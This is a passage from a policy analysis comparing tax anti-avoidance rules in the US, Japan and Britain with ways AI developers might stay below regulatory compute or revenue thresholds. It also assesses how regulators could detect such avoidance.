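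Related companies can set whatever price they like between themselves, so tax authorities apply the arm's-length principle, taxing each company as if it had charged the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. The simplest method is to use the price of a comparable sale between independent companies. If there is none, the authority may add a normal profit margin to the seller's costs, or divide the joint profit according to what each side contributed.

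Computing is fairly easy to value in this way because many companies rent out the same chips. Model weights are much harder to value because laboratories rarely license their best models to outsiders for further training. In one dispute over hard-to-value assets, the US government argued that Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates had paid too little for the right to use its brands and formulas between 2007 and 2009. In 2020 a Tax Court judge largely agreed and added more than $9 billion to the company's income, and Coca-Cola appealed. That ruling came more than a decade after the tax years in question, and an AI regulator cannot wait that long to learn whether a developer was above a threshold.

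American arm's-length rules apply to companies under common control, and they define control broadly enough to include companies acting together to shift income. AI laws could use the same definition for computing power that one company supplies to another. The definition would probably still not cover an ordinary minority investor that gives a laboratory free computing power for commercial reasons.

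### Rules against splitting

Japan's VAT law had a rule against splitting, but it was easy to get around because it described one form of splitting very precisely. It combined a new company with its parent only if the parent had founded it by contributing assets instead of cash and a small group held the shares. A group could avoid the rule by putting in cash, which was simpler anyway. Even when the rule applied, a subsidiary in a different industry could be taxed separately in later years.

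Japan then reduced the gain from splitting by bringing the assumed purchases closer to each industry's real ones and lowering the threshold to ¥400 million in 1991 and ¥200 million in 1997. The share of new subsidiaries with sales below ¥500 million rose by 6.7 percentage points after the tax began and fell by 4.3 and then 4.7 points around the two later changes. Onji found that the decline had started before the first of these changes, perhaps because groups had already split off the parts that were easiest to separate, so the reforms explain only part of the decline.

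Britain's tax authority has a broader power to direct people who run what is really one business to register for VAT as one. Officials look at financial, economic and organisational links, such as shared premises, staff, customers or management. A financial link may exist if one part could not survive without support from another. A typical case of one business split in two is a pub in which one spouse sells the drinks and the other, supposedly as a separate business, sells the food.

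Until 1997 officials also had to show that avoiding registration was a main reason for the arrangement. Parliament removed that condition, so an honest commercial motive is no longer a complete defence. This approach would suit an AI law fairly well, because a start-up that could not train its model without a laboratory's free computing, weights and engineers has strong links to that laboratory, whatever the reason for the help. But a direction generally applies only from when the authority issues it, so a developer could finish training a model before a regulator acted.

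British corporation tax uses a more mechanical rule, which divides the profit thresholds by the number of companies under common control. A single company pays a lower rate on profits below £50,000 and the full rate on profits above £250,000. If an owner has five companies, the thresholds for each are £10,000 and £50,000. The tax authority doesn't need to add up the companies' accounts, and creating another company only lowers the thresholds further.

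For AI developers, dividing the threshold among a group's companies would work less well than adding up their revenue. In the earlier example of a parent that owns a laboratory and a data-centre company, dividing California's $500 million threshold by three gives each company a threshold of about $167 million. The laboratory, with $40 million in sales, would stay below that, although the group's combined sales are far above $500 million.

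### Rules about purpose

Precise rules leave gaps, so many countries also have a general rule against tax avoidance. American courts have long ignored transactions whose only purpose is to reduce tax. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer created a company, used it to transfer shares to herself and dissolved it, all within a week. Every step followed the wording of the statute, but the Supreme Court taxed her as if the company had not existed.

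Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into law in 2010. A transaction now has to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. Failing the test carries a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Congress's forecasters expected the change to raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, though nobody can directly count the schemes that a rule discourages.

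Britain's general anti-abuse rule, introduced in 2013, applies only to arrangements that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. In 2016 Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the tax avoided. An independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority applies the rule. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that had rewarded its staff in gold bullion, and it found the arrangement unreasonable.

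Such rules work best against arrangements that make no sense without the tax saving, such as a company that exists for six days. Free computing is a less obvious case because the laboratory really uses the chips to train a model, and the cloud company may hope to gain a long-term customer. Under the American test, the deal would change the laboratory's economic position and would probably have a substantial commercial purpose, so it would pass even if staying below a threshold had also been a motive. To catch it, an AI law would need a lower standard, such as whether avoiding the threshold was one of the main purposes.

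A lower standard would take more work to apply, because regulators would have to read internal documents and reconstruct negotiations, which market-price valuation does not require.

### From thousands of firms to a few developers

The tax studies best support predictions about splitting by AI developers and about how they adjust reported revenue. The studies contain almost nothing on distillation or shared weights, which change the count of computing operations and have no real equivalent in tax.

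Firms that reduced their reported size usually did so by a limited amount. The Spanish firms that did this cut it by less than 10%, and more than 95% of the multinationals that dropped below the reporting threshold had been less than 50% above it. If developers did the same, models planned at up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations might end up below the American compute threshold, but those at 10^27 would not. In-kind provision could extend that range, as splitting did in Japan, where companies up to about twice the VAT threshold could get below it and keep all their business.

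The largest laboratories are unlikely to behave like the small Japanese groups. Listed companies bunched much less than private ones just below the reporting threshold, and well-known companies raised their tax payments as publicity approached. The tax evidence suggests that private developers slightly above a threshold are more likely to try to get below it, especially if they have practices they would rather not show an inspector. If low-tax multinationals are a guide, the developers that stay below a threshold could be those that most need supervision.

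The incentive to stay below an AI threshold may still be weak. In both the Spanish and the €750 million cases, firms expected to pay more tax if they were examined closely, whereas California's publication duties reveal far less than a tax audit.

Bunching estimates would also not help a regulator check what developers do. Hugger needed data on thousands of companies to detect about 50 extra ones below a threshold. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, and two of them could easily fall just below a threshold by chance. With so few developers, though, a regulator could examine each one's contracts, ownership and use of computing, which Spain's tax unit could never have done for 35,000 firms. The regulator would have to keep checking for several years, because the excess below the reporting threshold was nearly four times as large in the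 third year as in the first.
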